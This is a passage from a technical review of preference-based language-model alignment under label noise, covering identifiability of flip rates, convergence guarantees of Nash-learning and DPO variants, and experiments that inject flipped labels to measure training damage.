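*When Human Preferences Flip* (Xu, Ye et al., 2025) models the flip rate in preference data as a logistic function of a few features: the lengths of the responses, how predictable they are under the model, and their rewards under the current model. Its method, FA-DPO, alternates between fitting this function and training the language model with a forward-corrected loss. Xu and colleagues prove that if the flip rates are right, the corrected loss has the same minimiser as training on clean labels. They also prove that the estimated flip function converges quickly to the best one if the preferences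 are right. Each theorem assumes what the other is meant to establish, and neither shows that a method starting with both unknown will find the true flip rates and preferences.

In the three-response example, the false rewards can fit as well as the true ones. One of the features is the absolute reward gap between the two responses, and a logistic function of this gap can equal 0.26 at a gap of 2 and 0.18 at a gap of 4. Data with many different gaps would narrow the choice, but only because the real flip rates are unlikely to follow a logistic curve under false rewards. If they don't follow one under the true rewards either, this evidence can't distinguish the true rewards from false ones.

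*Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* describes learning under such noise as an open challenge. Its method, SelectiveRM, tries to reduce the effect of wrong labels without identifying the flip rates. It compares each label with the model's scores for similar texts and leaves out the labels that fit worst. The paper's theorem bounds the model's loss on clean labels by a measure of this misfit plus a term proportional to the average error rate, and collecting more data does not remove that term. Leaving out suspicious labels should reduce it, but the reduced bound then covers only the remaining labels. If annotators make the same mistake on all similar texts, the wrong labels are consistent with each other and the filter keeps them.

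### Preferences and irrationality

The trade-off between P and ε is a small instance of a more general result. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) considers a machine that is meant to infer what people want from what they do. The paper models a person as a reward function and a planner, which turns the reward into behaviour and includes every bias and weakness. The machine has perfect data on the person's behaviour in every situation, but no other information.

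Their first theorem is that every reward function is compatible with any behaviour. The proof takes one line, because one can always choose a planner that ignores the reward and outputs the observed behaviour. So whatever the machine does, its regret (the value lost compared with the best course of action) is at least half the largest possible under some reward function that fits the evidence.

This may look like a trick that a preference for simple explanations would defeat. Most of the paper argues that it would not. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest program that describes a planner and a reward together, and they construct three absurd explanations that are close to the shortest possible:

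- The person wants nothing and just behaves this way.
- The person wants to do exactly what they do at each moment, and does it perfectly.
- The person wants the opposite of everything they do, and fails every time.

Reversing both the true planner and the true reward also gives an explanation of the behavior that is about as short as the true one. The mirror solutions for flipped labels are an example of the same ambiguity, since an annotator with a flip rate of 0.1 produces the same labels as one with the opposite preferences and a flip rate of 0.9.

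The argument is weaker in its claim that the true explanation is considerably longer than the absurd ones, which it needs in order to conclude that simplicity favours the absurd ones. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that the true explanation is longer because human biases are numerous and varied, but they state this as a conjecture. Their results also depend on the programming language being "reasonable", which has no agreed definition.

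Armstrong and Mindermann's setting is also more permissive than the flip model. Their planner can be any function, whereas uniform noise is described by a single number. That is why the labels could at least determine the direction of each preference under uniform noise. Every restriction on the noise is a restriction on the planner, and they call such a restriction a normative assumption when observation alone can't justify it. Calling a label a mistake is such an assumption unless something besides the label supports it.

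### Whether modest assumptions are enough

Armstrong and Mindermann say their result is no reason for despair. People judge one another's preferences and lapses all the time, and often agree, so they must share assumptions that make the problem solvable. Armstrong and Mindermann hope that a few minimal assumptions, combined with enough data, will make it solvable for machines too.

*On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) tested in simulation whether a neural network could infer both an agent's rewards and the way it planned. The agents moved around 14-by-14 grids in which seven squares carried a reward or a penalty. Some agents planned perfectly, while others were short-sighted, overconfident, underconfident, or prone to give in to nearby rewards. Each type also had a version that chose partly at random. The researchers assumed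 that an agent plans the same way on every grid and that its planning is close to optimal. They built in the second assumption by first training the network to imitate a perfect planner. They scored the network by the share of the maximum reward that an agent could earn by acting on the inferred rewards.

| What the method assumed about the agent | Average score |
|---|---|
| Perfect planning | 67.0% |
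| Random choice that favours better options | 79.7% |
| Unknown planning, starting close to optimal | 86.4% |
| Unknown planning, with the true rewards given for some grids | 89.5% |
| Unknown planning, with no starting assumption | 2.6% |

The score in the last row is low, as expected from the impossibility result, and one modest assumption raised it from 2.6% to 86.4%. In the row above it, the network received the true rewards for 7,000 examples, the equivalent of anchor points, and scored slightly higher than 86.4%.

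For a perfect planner, however, the networks that learned the planning scored about 87%, while an exact calculation of the plan scored 98.1%. Shah and colleagues conclude that this loss outweighs the benefit of learning the biases. Their detailed results support this for agents with a bias but no randomness, where the exact calculation usually scored higher even though it assumed perfect planning. But it failed badly on some agents that chose partly at random, scoring only 8.7% on those with no other bias. In this experiment, then, ignoring randomness could do far more harm than ignoring a bias.

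All the agents were artificial, and all were close to optimal or at least tended to choose better options. The experiment therefore shows that a modest assumption can be enough when it is true. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (2022) shows that, under certain conditions, small errors in the model of the person cause only small errors in the inferred reward, which is some reassurance when an assumption is only nearly true.

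Flipped labels behave this way as long as the flip rate ε is well below one half. A small error in the assumed ε causes an error about (2P − 1)/(1 − 2ε) times as large in the corrected preference. For P = 0.8, this factor is 1 at ε = 0.2 and 3 at ε = 0.4.

A developer can also assume only a range for the flip rate ε, without assuming any shape for P. The rate may then differ from pair to pair within that range. If every flip rate lies between 0.05 and 0.15, an observed preference of 0.68 means that P lies between 0.70 and 0.76. With rates from 0 to 0.2, P lies between 0.68 and 0.8, and with rates from 0.05 to 0.35, it lies between 0.70 and 1. The direction of the preference is certain in all three cases, and the first range also gives a fairly good idea of its strength.

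The range has to come from somewhere other than the labels, such as planted pairs, repeated questions or careful relabelling. An average from any of these sources can hide the pairs on which most annotators are wrong. If 70% of annotators believe a confidently worded false answer that nobody would prefer after checking it, the correct answer has P = 1 but an observed preference of 0.3. A developer who assumes that flip rates never exceed 0.2 will calculate that P lies between 0.17 and 0.3, and will train the model to give the false answer.

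## Theory: why faster convergence leaves the noise in place

Since 2023 many papers have sped up alignment, and some describe their methods as robust to noise. These methods do converge faster, but to the solution defined by whatever preference function they are given. If errors have turned the original preference function P into a noisy one, Q, a faster method reaches Q's solution sooner.

### The solution that Nash learning seeks

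Bradley–Terry scores can't represent a cycle, such as the earlier one in which two-to-one majorities prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. Munos, Valko and colleagues (2024), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, drop the scores and treat alignment as a game. Each of two players submits a policy, a rule that gives every response to a prompt a probability (a language model is one). A player's payoff is the probability that a randomly chosen person prefers their policy's response to the opponent's. The aim is to find

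π\* = argmax over π of the minimum over π′ of P(π ≻ π′),

the policy that does best against its toughest opponent. This is a Nash equilibrium, in which neither player can gain by changing only their own policy. Because both players have the same options, the equilibrium policy wins at least half the time against any other. In the cycle above, a model that always answers A loses two times in three to one that always answers C. A model that gives each answer a third of the time loses to nothing more than half the time, so it is the equilibrium.

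Most methods also penalise each player for straying from the starting model π₀, with weight β. The equilibrium of this regularised game satisfies

π(y) ∝ π₀(y) · exp(P(y ≻ π)/β),

where P(y ≻ π) is the probability that people prefer y to a response drawn from π itself. The policy appears on both sides, so algorithms have to approach the solution in steps.

The simplest algorithm, mirror descent, raises the probability of the responses that most often beat the current model. When preferences form a cycle, the model circles the equilibrium without settling. If it favours A, C is the best reply, and if it favours C, B is. The average of the models produced during training does converge to the equilibrium, but using it means storing all of them. Last-iterate convergence means that the final model itself is guaranteed to reach the equilibrium.

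### What the faster methods guarantee

*A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Swamy, Dann and colleagues, 2024) introduces SPO, in which a model competes against its own outputs. Its main theorem covers the average of the models produced during training. Munos and colleagues obtain last-iterate convergence, meaning that the final model itself converges, with Nash-MD, in which the opponent is a blend of the current model and the starting one.

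Later methods converge faster by changing the update. *Magnetic Preference Optimization* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2024) pulls every step towards a reference model, the "magnet", and periodically replaces the magnet with the current model. These replacements lead the sequence of models to the equilibrium of the unpenalized game. *Faster WIND* (Yang, Mei and colleagues, 2024) uses a similar update as a less compute-intensive substitute for repeatedly training a model to imitate the best of several of its own answers. EGPO, by Zhou and colleagues, takes a trial step, measures the win rates there, then returns to the starting point and uses those win rates for the real step.

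Two other papers speed up DPO. *Accelerated Preference Optimization for Large Language Model Alignment* (He, Yuan and Gu, 2024) runs DPO in rounds and adds momentum. After each round, it pushes the model a little further, by an amount α, in the direction the model has just moved. *The Crucial Role of Samplers in Online Direct Preference Optimization* (Shi, Zhou and Du, 2025) changes which pairs people compare.

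| Method | Model covered | Solution approached | Distance left after T steps, without sampling error |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPO | Average of all models | Game without penalty | About 1/√T, or 1/T if one option clearly wins |
| Nash-MD | Final | Regularised game | At most 8/(β²(T + 1)) |
| Magnetic preference optimization | Final | Regularised game, then the game without penalty | Proportional to (1/(1 + ηβ))^T for each magnet |
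| WIND | Final | Regularised game | Proportional to (1/(1 + ηβ))^T |
| EGPO | Final | Regularised game; with a tiny β, the game without penalty | Proportional to (1 − ηβ)^T; about 1/T without penalty |
| Accelerated DPO | Final | Response with the highest reward | About (1 − α)β/T |
| DPO with mixed sampling | Final | Penalised Bradley–Terry solution | At most 0.611^(2^T − 1) |

Here η is the learning rate, and the measure of distance differs between rows. Nash-MD, WIND and EGPO all have worst-case bounds on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the equilibrium to the model, so we can compare their guarantees directly, though not their actual running times. With β = 0.1, ten possible responses, a starting divergence of 1 and a target of 0.01, the bounds require about 80,000 steps for Nash-MD, 970 for EGPO and 460 for WIND.

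Choosing pairs well gives an even larger gain. Shi and colleagues bound the error in the reward differences that DPO implies. After five exact steps, the bound is 0.07 if DPO compares all pairs equally often and about 0.0000002 if it uses their mixed sampling.

### Noise that averages out

EGPO's theorem includes noise, which makes it the natural place to look for protection against bad labels. If m is the number of possible responses, then on average

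KL(π\* ‖ π_T) ≤ (1 − ηβ)^T · KL(π\* ‖ π₀) + 4σ² log(3m)/β.

The term with the exponent T is the starting distance, which shrinks by the same factor at every step. With β = 0.1, ten responses and the highest learning rate the theorem allows, it halves about every 146 steps.

The other term doesn't depend on T. It arises because each update needs the win rate of every response against the current model, and a developer can only estimate these rates from a limited number of comparisons. The variance of the estimates is at most σ². With n comparisons per response, σ² can be as low as 1/(4n), which makes the term 34/n in this example, or 0.34 for 100 comparisons and 0.0034 for 10,000. *Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Tiapkin, Calandriello and colleagues, 2025) points out that the analysis therefore implicitly requires increasingly large batches of comparisons as training goes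 on.

The theorem requires the noise in each update to have mean zero. Zhou and colleagues take P to be the ground truth and assume that asking human annotators gives access to it. When annotators make errors, the frequency in the collected labels has three parts:

recorded frequency = P + (Q − P) + sampling error.

EGPO is robust only to sampling error, which has mean zero. The difference Q − P is the same at every step, and more comparisons don't shrink it. The theorem still applies when labels are flipped, but with Q in place of P, so the model converges just as fast to the equilibrium of the noisy preferences.

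The same holds for mixed sampling in DPO. Shi and colleagues prove that if the gradient noise is unbiased with scale σ, the typical error in a reward difference falls to at most 14σ after about log(1/σ) steps. For σ = 0.001, that means an error of 0.014 after six steps. If annotators also flip 20% of labels, a true reward difference of 1 looks like 0.57 in the labels. This error of 0.43 is about 30 times the bound. The theorem doesn't cover it because it assumes that people's answers follow the Bradley–Terry model exactly.

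### Error that no number of steps removes

The WIND theorem does include a term for wrong preferences. Yang and colleagues allow the developer to replace the true preference function with an imperfect judge, for example a language model. They write δ for the largest gap between the judge's preference and the true one, over all prompts and pairs, and prove that with high probability

KL(π\* ‖ π_T) ≤ (1/(1 + ηβ))^T · KL(π\* ‖ π₀) + (2/β)δ + sampling term.

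Here π\* is the equilibrium of the true preferences, so the bound limits the distance to the answer people want. The sampling term shrinks as the developer draws more pairs of responses at each step, but the judge-error term, (2/β)δ, remains even with unlimited steps and samples. At β = 0.1, every 0.01 of judge error adds 0.2 to the bound.

The harm from a given δ depends on the kind of error. Suppose the starting model assigns equal probability to two responses and everyone prefers the first. A judge that flips 20% of its verdicts has δ = 0.2, for which the bound allows a divergence of 4, but the actual divergence at the equilibrium is only about 0.03. In the same setting, a judge that always picks the wrong response has δ = 1, for which the bound allows 20, and the actual divergence is 4.9. The bound is very loose for errors that leave the winner unchanged and much closer for errors that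 reverse it.

Judge error also increases the number of samples needed. The sampling term includes a constant that contains exp(2δ/β), so at β = 0.1, a δ of 0.2 multiplies the number of pairs needed per step by up to 55. Yang and colleagues calculate how many samples their method needs for a given accuracy "assuming no model approximation error", that is, for δ = 0.

Their δ differs somewhat from the labelling error in the flip model, because their set-up assumes the true preference is always 0, ½ or 1, depending on which response has the higher reward. A judge that correctly reports an 80 to 20 split among people would therefore also have δ = 0.2. Someone trying to recover P would want to remove the labelling errors but keep that split.

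### Uniform flips act like a stronger penalty

For Nash learning, uniform noise turns out to be surprisingly mild. Flips at rate ε replace P with ε + (1 − 2ε)P, so the win rate of each response against the model becomes

Q(y ≻ π) = ε + (1 − 2ε) · P(y ≻ π).

Put this into the equation for the regularised equilibrium. The added ε multiplies every response's weight by the same amount, and it disappears when we make the probabilities sum to one. What remains is

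π(y) ∝ π₀(y) · exp( P(y ≻ π) / [β/(1 − 2ε)] ),

which is the equation for the clean game with β replaced by β/(1 − 2ε). At ε = 0.2, training on noisy labels with β = 0.1 gives the same model as training on clean labels with β = 0.167. At ε = 0.4, the effective β is 0.5.

With two responses, the equation implies that training adds (P − ½)/β to the log-odds of the first. If P = 0.8 and the starting model finds both equally likely, the clean equilibrium at β = 0.1 gives the first response 95% of the time. With 20% flips, this falls to 86%. Lowering β to 0.06 restores the clean probability for this pair and every other pair. Changing β can't do this in DPO, which uses log-odds, whereas Nash learning uses the probabilities themselves. A developer could undo uniform noise without estimating ε by having reliable judges check the trained model's answers and tuning β accordingly.

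Without a penalty, uniform flips don't change the equilibrium. They multiply every advantage over ½ by 1 − 2ε, so a policy that is unbeaten under P is also unbeaten under Q. This favors methods that aim at the game without a penalty, such as SPO and magnetic preference optimization. The drawback is that when one response beats all the others, their solution always gives that response, whether 51% or 99% of people prefer it.

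Even here, label flips slow training down. A flip rate of ε multiplies the payoff gap between a policy and its best opponent by 1 − 2ε, so a model has to get closer to the noisy equilibrium to be equally good under the clean preferences. Under EGPO's guarantee for this game, training takes about 1.7 times as many steps at a flip rate of 0.2.

### Errors that reverse the winner

Annotators often err in a consistent direction, for instance by favouring polished answers. Suppose 60% of people prefer a plain answer A to a polished answer B, so P = 0.6. Of those who prefer A, 30% mistakenly choose B, while nobody who prefers B makes a mistake. A then gets 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42 of the labels, so B appears to be the favourite. Any error rate above one in six among A's supporters would reverse the result.

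Only 18 labels in 100 are wrong here. If annotators made the same number of errors uniformly, A would still lead with 56%. Collecting more labels makes the result worse, since the majority of 101 labels favours A only about 5% of the time, compared with 42% for a single label.

Without a penalty, the noise moves the equilibrium from always answering A to always answering B. With β = 0.1 and a starting model that gives both answers equal probability, the correct solution answers A 73% of the time and the noisy one 31%. In log-odds of A, the correct solution is 1, but EGPO starts at 0 and converges to −0.8. Its distance from the correct solution grows with every step, from 1 at the start to 1.8 at convergence. At the highest learning rate the theorem allows, EGPO gets halfway to −0.8 in 35 steps. A method that converges twice as fast would approach the same wrong solution in half the time.

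When preferences form a cycle, where A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, errors on a single pair can have a larger effect. If label errors turn 30% of A's wins over B into losses, A's share against B falls from 67% to 47%. B now beats both A and C, so the equilibrium without a penalty changes from an even mix of all three to choosing B every time.

### What these papers take P to be

The separation between convergence and recovery follows more from how these papers define P than from any explicit statement. Munos and colleagues define P as the probability that a random person prefers y to y′. They fit a preference model to people's choices and show that, with unlimited data, the model reproduces P. This is correct if every recorded choice is the person's actual preference, but if some are errors, the model reproduces Q instead.

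*Magnetic Preference Optimization* criticises earlier methods for failing to reflect true human preferences. The objection concerns the penalty, which keeps the solution away from the equilibrium of the original game, rather than errors in the labels. Zhou and colleagues list three limitations of EGPO, none of which concerns the labels: the simplified model class in its theory, the two updates needed per step, and a slower convergence rate than DPO with mixed sampling.

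Their experiment treated P as given, using as ground truth a 2-billion-parameter language model that they had trained on a mixture of public preference datasets. EGPO's best versions beat the starting model 77% of the time, more than any of the five other methods tested, but the ground-truth model that had guided the training was also the judge. If it had learned annotators' errors from those datasets, a method that exploited the errors more efficiently would have scored higher. Tiapkin and colleagues used a separate, larger judge for evaluation, which is a better check, though the two judges may share some errors. In their impact statement, they name "reinforcing annotator biases" as a risk of this line of work.

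Swamy and colleagues come closest to addressing the problem. They tested SPO on simulated control tasks in which the true preference always favours the attempt with the higher reward, and flipped the answers at random. SPO did as well as a method that also trains a reward model on some tasks, and noticeably worse on others. They had expected this, because a reward model averages the noise over many comparisons and SPO does not. The result is in tension with the paper's description of SPO as more robust to noisy preferences than earlier work. They leave to future research whether a learned preference model would close the gap, and how to handle uncertainty in learned preference functions.

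The flips in that experiment were uniform, so they didn't change which behaviour was best, and SPO's losses came from slower or less stable learning. The experiment doesn't test errors that reverse a preference.

### Where speed and noise do interact

The choice of algorithm can matter for noisy labels, and momentum is one example. He et al. bound the shortfall in reward by the sum of an optimisation error, proportional to (1 − α)/T, and a statistical error, proportional to 1/((1 − α)√N), where N is the number of labels per round. At α = 0.3, the value they mostly used, momentum cuts the optimisation error by 30% but raises the statistical error by 43%. Offsetting that increase takes about twice as many labels. The statistical error also grows with the number of rounds, so for a fixed N, further rounds eventually make the bound worse.

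Momentum can also compensate for uniform flips. With P = 0.8 and ε = 0.2, the model learns a reward difference of 0.75 instead of 1.39 in each round of DPO, so it needs almost twice as many rounds to favour the better response as strongly. In the long run, momentum multiplies the effect of each round by 1/(1 − α), so an α of about 0.46 would offset this slowdown.

Momentum multiplies the effect of a consistent bias just as much. He and colleagues labelled their pairs with PairRM, a small ranking model that tends to choose longer answers, and they note that this effect accumulates over rounds. The average answer had 1,676 characters before training. After three rounds it had 2,736 with ordinary DPO and 2,950 with momentum. Not all of this increase is error, since people also tend to like longer answers. Momentum also reached a win rate of about 37.5% in two rounds with answers of 2,636 characters,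 while ordinary DPO needed three rounds and longer answers. But after the same number of rounds, the model trained with momentum had absorbed more of the ranker's bias toward length.

Early stopping is another possible link. Neural networks often fit the patterns that many labels share before they memorise individual wrong labels, so stopping early can keep scattered errors out of the model. But it can't distinguish an error that many labels share from a preference that many labels share. In the reversal example, where the correct figure for A is 73%, stopping halfway leaves A at 40% instead of 31%, which limits the harm. For the pair with P = 0.8 and uniform flips, however, stopping halfway gives the better response 71% of the time, compared with 86% after full training and 95% with clean labels. A real dataset may well contain both types of pair, and the labels don't show which are which.

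The choice of pairs can also change which rewards training converges to. The mixed sampling of Shi and colleagues compares likely winners with likely losers more often, because the logistic curve is flat at large reward gaps and errors there would otherwise shrink slowly. With clean Bradley–Terry labels, this affects only the speed of convergence. When labels are flipped at a uniform rate, no set of rewards fits every pair exactly, so the fitted rewards depend on how often each pair is compared.

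Suppose people prefer response A to B with probability 0.8, and B to C with the same probability. The true reward gap between A and C is then 2.77. If 20% of the labels are flipped, DPO learns a gap of 1.31 when people compare all three pairs equally often. It learns about 1.51 if almost all comparisons are between neighbours, and about 1.18 if almost all are between A and C. Concentrating comparisons on the pair with the widest gap therefore gives the worst estimate of that gap. The preference models used in Nash learning avoid this problem in principle, because they can hold a separate value for each pair. Munos and colleagues point out that the ideal fit then doesn't depend on how the developer samples the pairs.

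### Recovering first, converging second

A developer can combine the two lines of work by estimating P from the noisy labels and then giving the estimate to whichever method converges fastest. In the WIND bound, halving the largest error in the estimate halves the part of the bound that more training cannot remove. Even a correction that assumes too low a flip rate removes part of the error.

Correction increases sampling error. At ε = 0.2, it multiplies the noise term in EGPO's bound by 2.8. More comparisons can offset this increase, but not an uncorrected difference Q − P.

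However, the convergence methods can't supply the flip rate, because they use only answers to comparisons, and those alone don't determine it. Convergence and recovery also need different tests. A convergence experiment can take any judge as the truth and measure how quickly a model satisfies it. To test recovery, researchers have to know what the labels would have been without errors. The simplest way is to start with labels they accept as clean and flip some on purpose.

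## Controlled experiments: how much flipped labels damage training

Researchers usually measure the damage from label errors by adding errors deliberately. They take a preference dataset, treat its labels as correct, reverse a known share of them, and compare a model trained on the result with one trained on the untouched labels. *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization under Noisy Preference Labels* (2026), for example, swaps the two responses in each training pair with a preset probability and changes nothing else. Every training method gets the same swapped pairs, so chance differences in which pairs are swapped can't favor one method over another.

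### The last errors cost the most

Gao and colleagues ran an early systematic version of this experiment in 2024 on two tasks, summarising Reddit posts (the TL;DR dataset) and answering helpfully in a dialogue. For each task they trained an 11-billion-parameter reward model on human comparisons and treated the response it scored higher as the correct choice. A smaller, 770-million-parameter model wrote eight responses to each prompt, which made four pairs. The researchers labelled these pairs with a chosen share of errors and trained the smaller model on them with DPO. They measured success by the win rate, the share of test prompts on which the trained model's response scored higher than the starting model's.

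The paper's best-known finding is that when labels are already very noisy, 10 more points of noise can lower the win rate by 30 points. Above a noise rate of 40%, the drop is 20 to 30 points, but below 30% it is less than 10. Even with 45% of labels wrong, the trained model still beat the starting model more than half the time. Training made the model worse only when 50% of labels were wrong.

A simple calculation shows the same pattern. Suppose a model learns which of two kinds of response is better by following the majority label across 25 similar pairs. With 30% of labels flipped, the majority is right 98% of the time. This falls to 85% with 40% flipped, 69% with 45%, and 50% with half flipped, so pooling the labels offsets most of the errors until the flip rate gets close to half.

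Wang and colleagues used the same design with newer models and GPT-5 as the judge. The table shows win rates against the starting model for training without noise correction. For the reward models, the starting model wrote 20 answers and the reward model picked one.

| Method, model and dataset | No added flips | 20% flipped | 40% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model, Llama-3.2-3B, HH | 80.0 | 78.3 | 69.7 |
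| Reward model, Llama-3.2-3B, TL;DR | 79.4 | 76.4 | 69.1 |
| Reward model, Qwen-3-1.7B, HH | 63.4 | 55.5 | 43.9 |
| Reward model, Qwen-3-1.7B, TL;DR | 81.3 | 76.2 | 63.3 |
| DPO, Llama-3.2-3B, HH | 85.4 | 80.4 | 69.8 |
| DPO, Llama-3.2-3B, TL;DR | 72.2 | 64.6 | 56.1 |
| DPO, Qwen-3-1.7B, HH | 75.4 | 68.2 | 58.2 |
| DPO, Qwen-3-1.7B, TL;DR | 73.9 | 65.4 | 54.5 |

In every row, performance drops more between 20% and 40% flipped labels than between 0% and 20%. The total drop ranges from about 10 points for the Llama reward models to almost 20 for the Qwen reward model on HH. At 40% flipped labels, using that Qwen model to select from 20 answers gave worse results than taking the starting model's default answer.

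### A theory of the curve

Im and Li (2025), in *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?*, explain why the damage comes late. Because developers usually fine-tune language models only briefly, they analyse a limited number of training steps, while the loss is still within a constant factor of its initial value. Much of learning theory instead describes models that have fitted their data almost perfectly. Their result covers DPO and two related methods, IPO (which uses a squared loss) and SLiC (which uses a hinge loss).

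In the simplified setting, each prompt's correct answer is one of two possible answers. The model represents each prompt as an embedding, a list of d numbers that gives a point on a sphere. The embeddings cluster around two directions, one for each correct answer. The parameter γ measures how tight the clusters are. The risk is the probability that the trained model ranks a new pair wrongly.

At the start of training, the model moves along the average of all the embeddings, each with a plus or minus sign given by its label. Flipped labels give embeddings the wrong sign, so flips at rate ε shrink this average by the factor 1 − 2ε but, in expectation, don't change its direction. Only random variation in the sampled prompts and flips changes the direction, and with N pairs its effect is of order √(log N/N). The model keeps separating the two clusters correctly until 1 − 2ε is about as small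 as this random effect.

The theorem makes this precise. With high probability, the risk is at most

c · exp(−dγ²/(5(2 + γ))), provided that ε ≤ 1/2 − C · ((2 + γ)/γ) · √(log N/N),

where c is a constant and C depends on how far apart the clusters are. For clusters that are loose or close together, the number of pairs needed grows at least as fast as 1/(1 − 2ε)², up to logarithmic factors. The bounds for robust DPO contain the same factor.

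Reversing every label reverses every prediction, so the average risks at ε and 1 − ε add up to one. Because of this symmetry, the risk at ε = 1/2 is exactly 1/2 and the risk curve has zero curvature there, so the risk approaches 1/2 in a nearly straight line. This part of the theorem holds for any number of pairs and any clusters.

The bound on the risk is much less useful in practice. Taken literally, the conditions in the full theorem can hold only if the clusters point in almost opposite directions, more than 156° apart, and the dataset has over 26 billion pairs. The theorem explains why accuracy stays high and then falls, but a developer can't use it to work out how many errors a real dataset can tolerate.

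Im and Li's experiments match the predicted shape. In simulations with 200 to 2,000 training points, accuracy fell slowly at first as the flip rate rose, then almost linearly near 50%. With tighter clusters and more data, accuracy stayed high up to a higher flip rate. They also trained Llama-3.1-8B on Anthropic's persona datasets, which contain statements that someone with a given trait would or wouldn't endorse. For "willingness to make acausal trades" (deals between agents that can't communicate), the two kinds of statement have well-separated embeddings, and accuracy stayed high up to a higher flip rate. For "desire to remove safety precautions", the embeddings are closer together, and the linear decline began at a lower flip rate.

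The separation also depends on the model. For the safety trait, the distance between the average embeddings was 3.3 in Llama-3.2-3B, 5.1 in Llama-3.1-8B and 7.2 in the instruction-tuned version of the 8B model. Models with larger distances were also more resistant to flipped labels. These models differ in size and training too, so the comparison doesn't isolate separation as the cause, but it suggests a check that developers could run before training with little compute. If the model barely separates the preferred and rejected responses, label errors will probably do more harm.

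### Flips that follow a rule

Random flips hit every kind of pair equally. Cho, Kim and Kim (2026), in *Learning Where It Matters*, compared them with flips chosen by response length, which made shorter answers look better. They trained Pythia-2.8B, a small open model, on Anthropic's HH dataset and measured how often it ranked test pairs correctly. The results for ordinary DPO were:

| Share of labels flipped | 0% | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% |
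|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random flips | 63.3% | 62.3% | 62.9% | 58.5% | 57.0% |
| Length-dependent flips | 63.3% | 51.7% | 54.3% | 54.3% | 52.0% |

Flipping 10% of labels at random lowered DPO's accuracy by one point, while flipping 10% by length lowered it by 11.6 points, almost everything the model had gained over guessing. Accuracy under length-dependent flips was lower at 10% than at 20% or 30%, so the individual figures are probably quite noisy. But at every flip rate, DPO's accuracy was between 4 and 11 points lower with length-dependent flips than with random ones. Dr. DPO, a variant designed to resist noise, fell below 50% accuracy once 20% of the labels were flipped by length.

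So few flips can do so much damage because they are concentrated on one kind of pair. Suppose 20 pairs in 100 have a large difference in length, and annotators chose the longer response in 14 of them. Randomly flipping 10% of all labels would leave the longer response preferred in about 13 of the 20. If all ten flips instead fall on those 14 pairs, the longer response is preferred in only 4. The overall flip rate is the same, but the labels now consistently favour short answers, and a model can learn that preference and apply it to all the other pairs.

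This limits a remark by Im and Li, who expect their theorem to hold with the average flip rate when the rate varies from pair to pair. Using the average works only if the flip rate is unrelated to a pair's content. In the length experiment, the average is a poor predictor of the damage.

Gao and colleagues found that the type of noise made no significant difference, but all three types they tested were mild, in that the correct label remained the more likely one on every pair. One flipped labels uniformly. Another drew each label from a Bradley–Terry model, with a temperature that set the error rate. The third added a random error to each response's score before comparing them. The last two put most wrong labels on pairs with similar scores.

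At a temperature of 1, the Bradley–Terry labels contain only randomness of choice, and their flip rate is zero. Interpolating between the temperatures that Gao and colleagues list gives a "noise rate" for this setting of about 21% on TL;DR and 29% on the dialogue task.

Rules that flip a whole group of labels are harsher. Xu and colleagues gave each pair a flip probability based on its features, then flipped every pair whose probability exceeded a threshold. Wu flipped either the 30% of pairs with the smallest reward margins or the 30% with the largest. Flipping the small-margin pairs changed the reward model's ranking on 40% of test pairs, compared with 23% for flipping the large-margin pairs and 44% for flipping half of all labels at random.

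Wu attributes this result to close pairs providing most of the training signal. But flipped labels produce the largest gradients on pairs that the model ranks correctly and confidently, so reversing clear pairs should do at least as much harm as reversing close ones. The result needs replication before anyone relies on it.

### Why the studies disagree

Some of the disagreement comes from different definitions of the noise rate. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) replaces labels with random ones instead of reversing them. When half the labels were replaced, accuracy on RewardBench, a benchmark of response pairs with known winners, fell from 84.3% to 75.7%. Since half the random labels are correct by chance, "50% noise" in that paper means a flip rate of about 25%.

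The measured damage depends even more on the metric. Wu trained two reward models on the HH dataset with randomly flipped labels. Flipping 10% of labels lowered the smaller model's accuracy by only 0.9 points, and its accuracy stayed above 61% with 30% flipped. But the average reward margin between the better and worse response halved at a flip rate of 16% in the smaller model and 33% in the larger one. *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (2024) also found that reward models kept most of their accuracy with 30% of labels flipped, while their confidence changed.

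The theory predicts this, because uniform flips weaken preferences without reversing them, and accuracy measures only their direction. The win rate is similarly limited, because it counts a narrow win the same as a decisive one.

Wu also used each reward model to pick the best of up to 64 responses. The picks of the model trained with 50% of labels flipped were no better than chance when scored by the model trained on unflipped labels. But the 50% model's own scores for its picks kept rising as the number of responses grew, so a developer watching only those scores would have thought the responses were steadily improving.

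Pretrained models also differ in what they have learned before training on any preference labels. *PaTaRM* (2025) reports that flipping 50% of labels reduced a Bradley–Terry model to chance, while the paper's own reward model remained substantially more robust. Labels flipped half the time carry no information about preferences, so any accuracy above chance must come from elsewhere, most likely from pretraining. The paper also reports a higher peak score with 10 to 20% of labels flipped than with none, and suggests that mild noise stops the model from relying on superficial patterns. This is weak evidence that noise helps, because the highest score in a training run tends to overstate performance.

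The measured loss depends on the scoring method, even for a single model. Cho and colleagues trained Mistral-7B with SimPO, a variant of DPO without a reference model, and flipped 20% of the labels in UltraFeedback, a common preference dataset. On AlpacaEval 2, where an AI judge compares answers, the win rate fell from 34.8% to 24.6%. When adjusted for answer length, it fell from 32.1% to 25.1%.

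### What injected flips leave out

The "clean" labels in these experiments usually contain errors already. Wang and colleagues say that a 0% flip rate in their tables doesn't mean the data is free of noise, and Im and Li avoided the HH dataset because they estimated its existing noise at 25 to 30%. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (2024) gives more direct evidence. Reversing the labels that its method identified as incorrect and then retraining improved a reward model's performance on validation data.

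If the original labels have an error rate of ε₀ and a researcher flips a further share η at random, the total error rate is

ε₀ + η − 2ε₀η,

because flipping a wrong label corrects it. With ε₀ = 0.25, adding 20% flips gives a total of 35%, and adding 40% gives 45%. A study that compares "0%", "20%" and "40%" would really be comparing 25%, 35% and 45%. Its baseline would already have lost half of every preference's distance from 1/2, and the experiment can't detect that loss.

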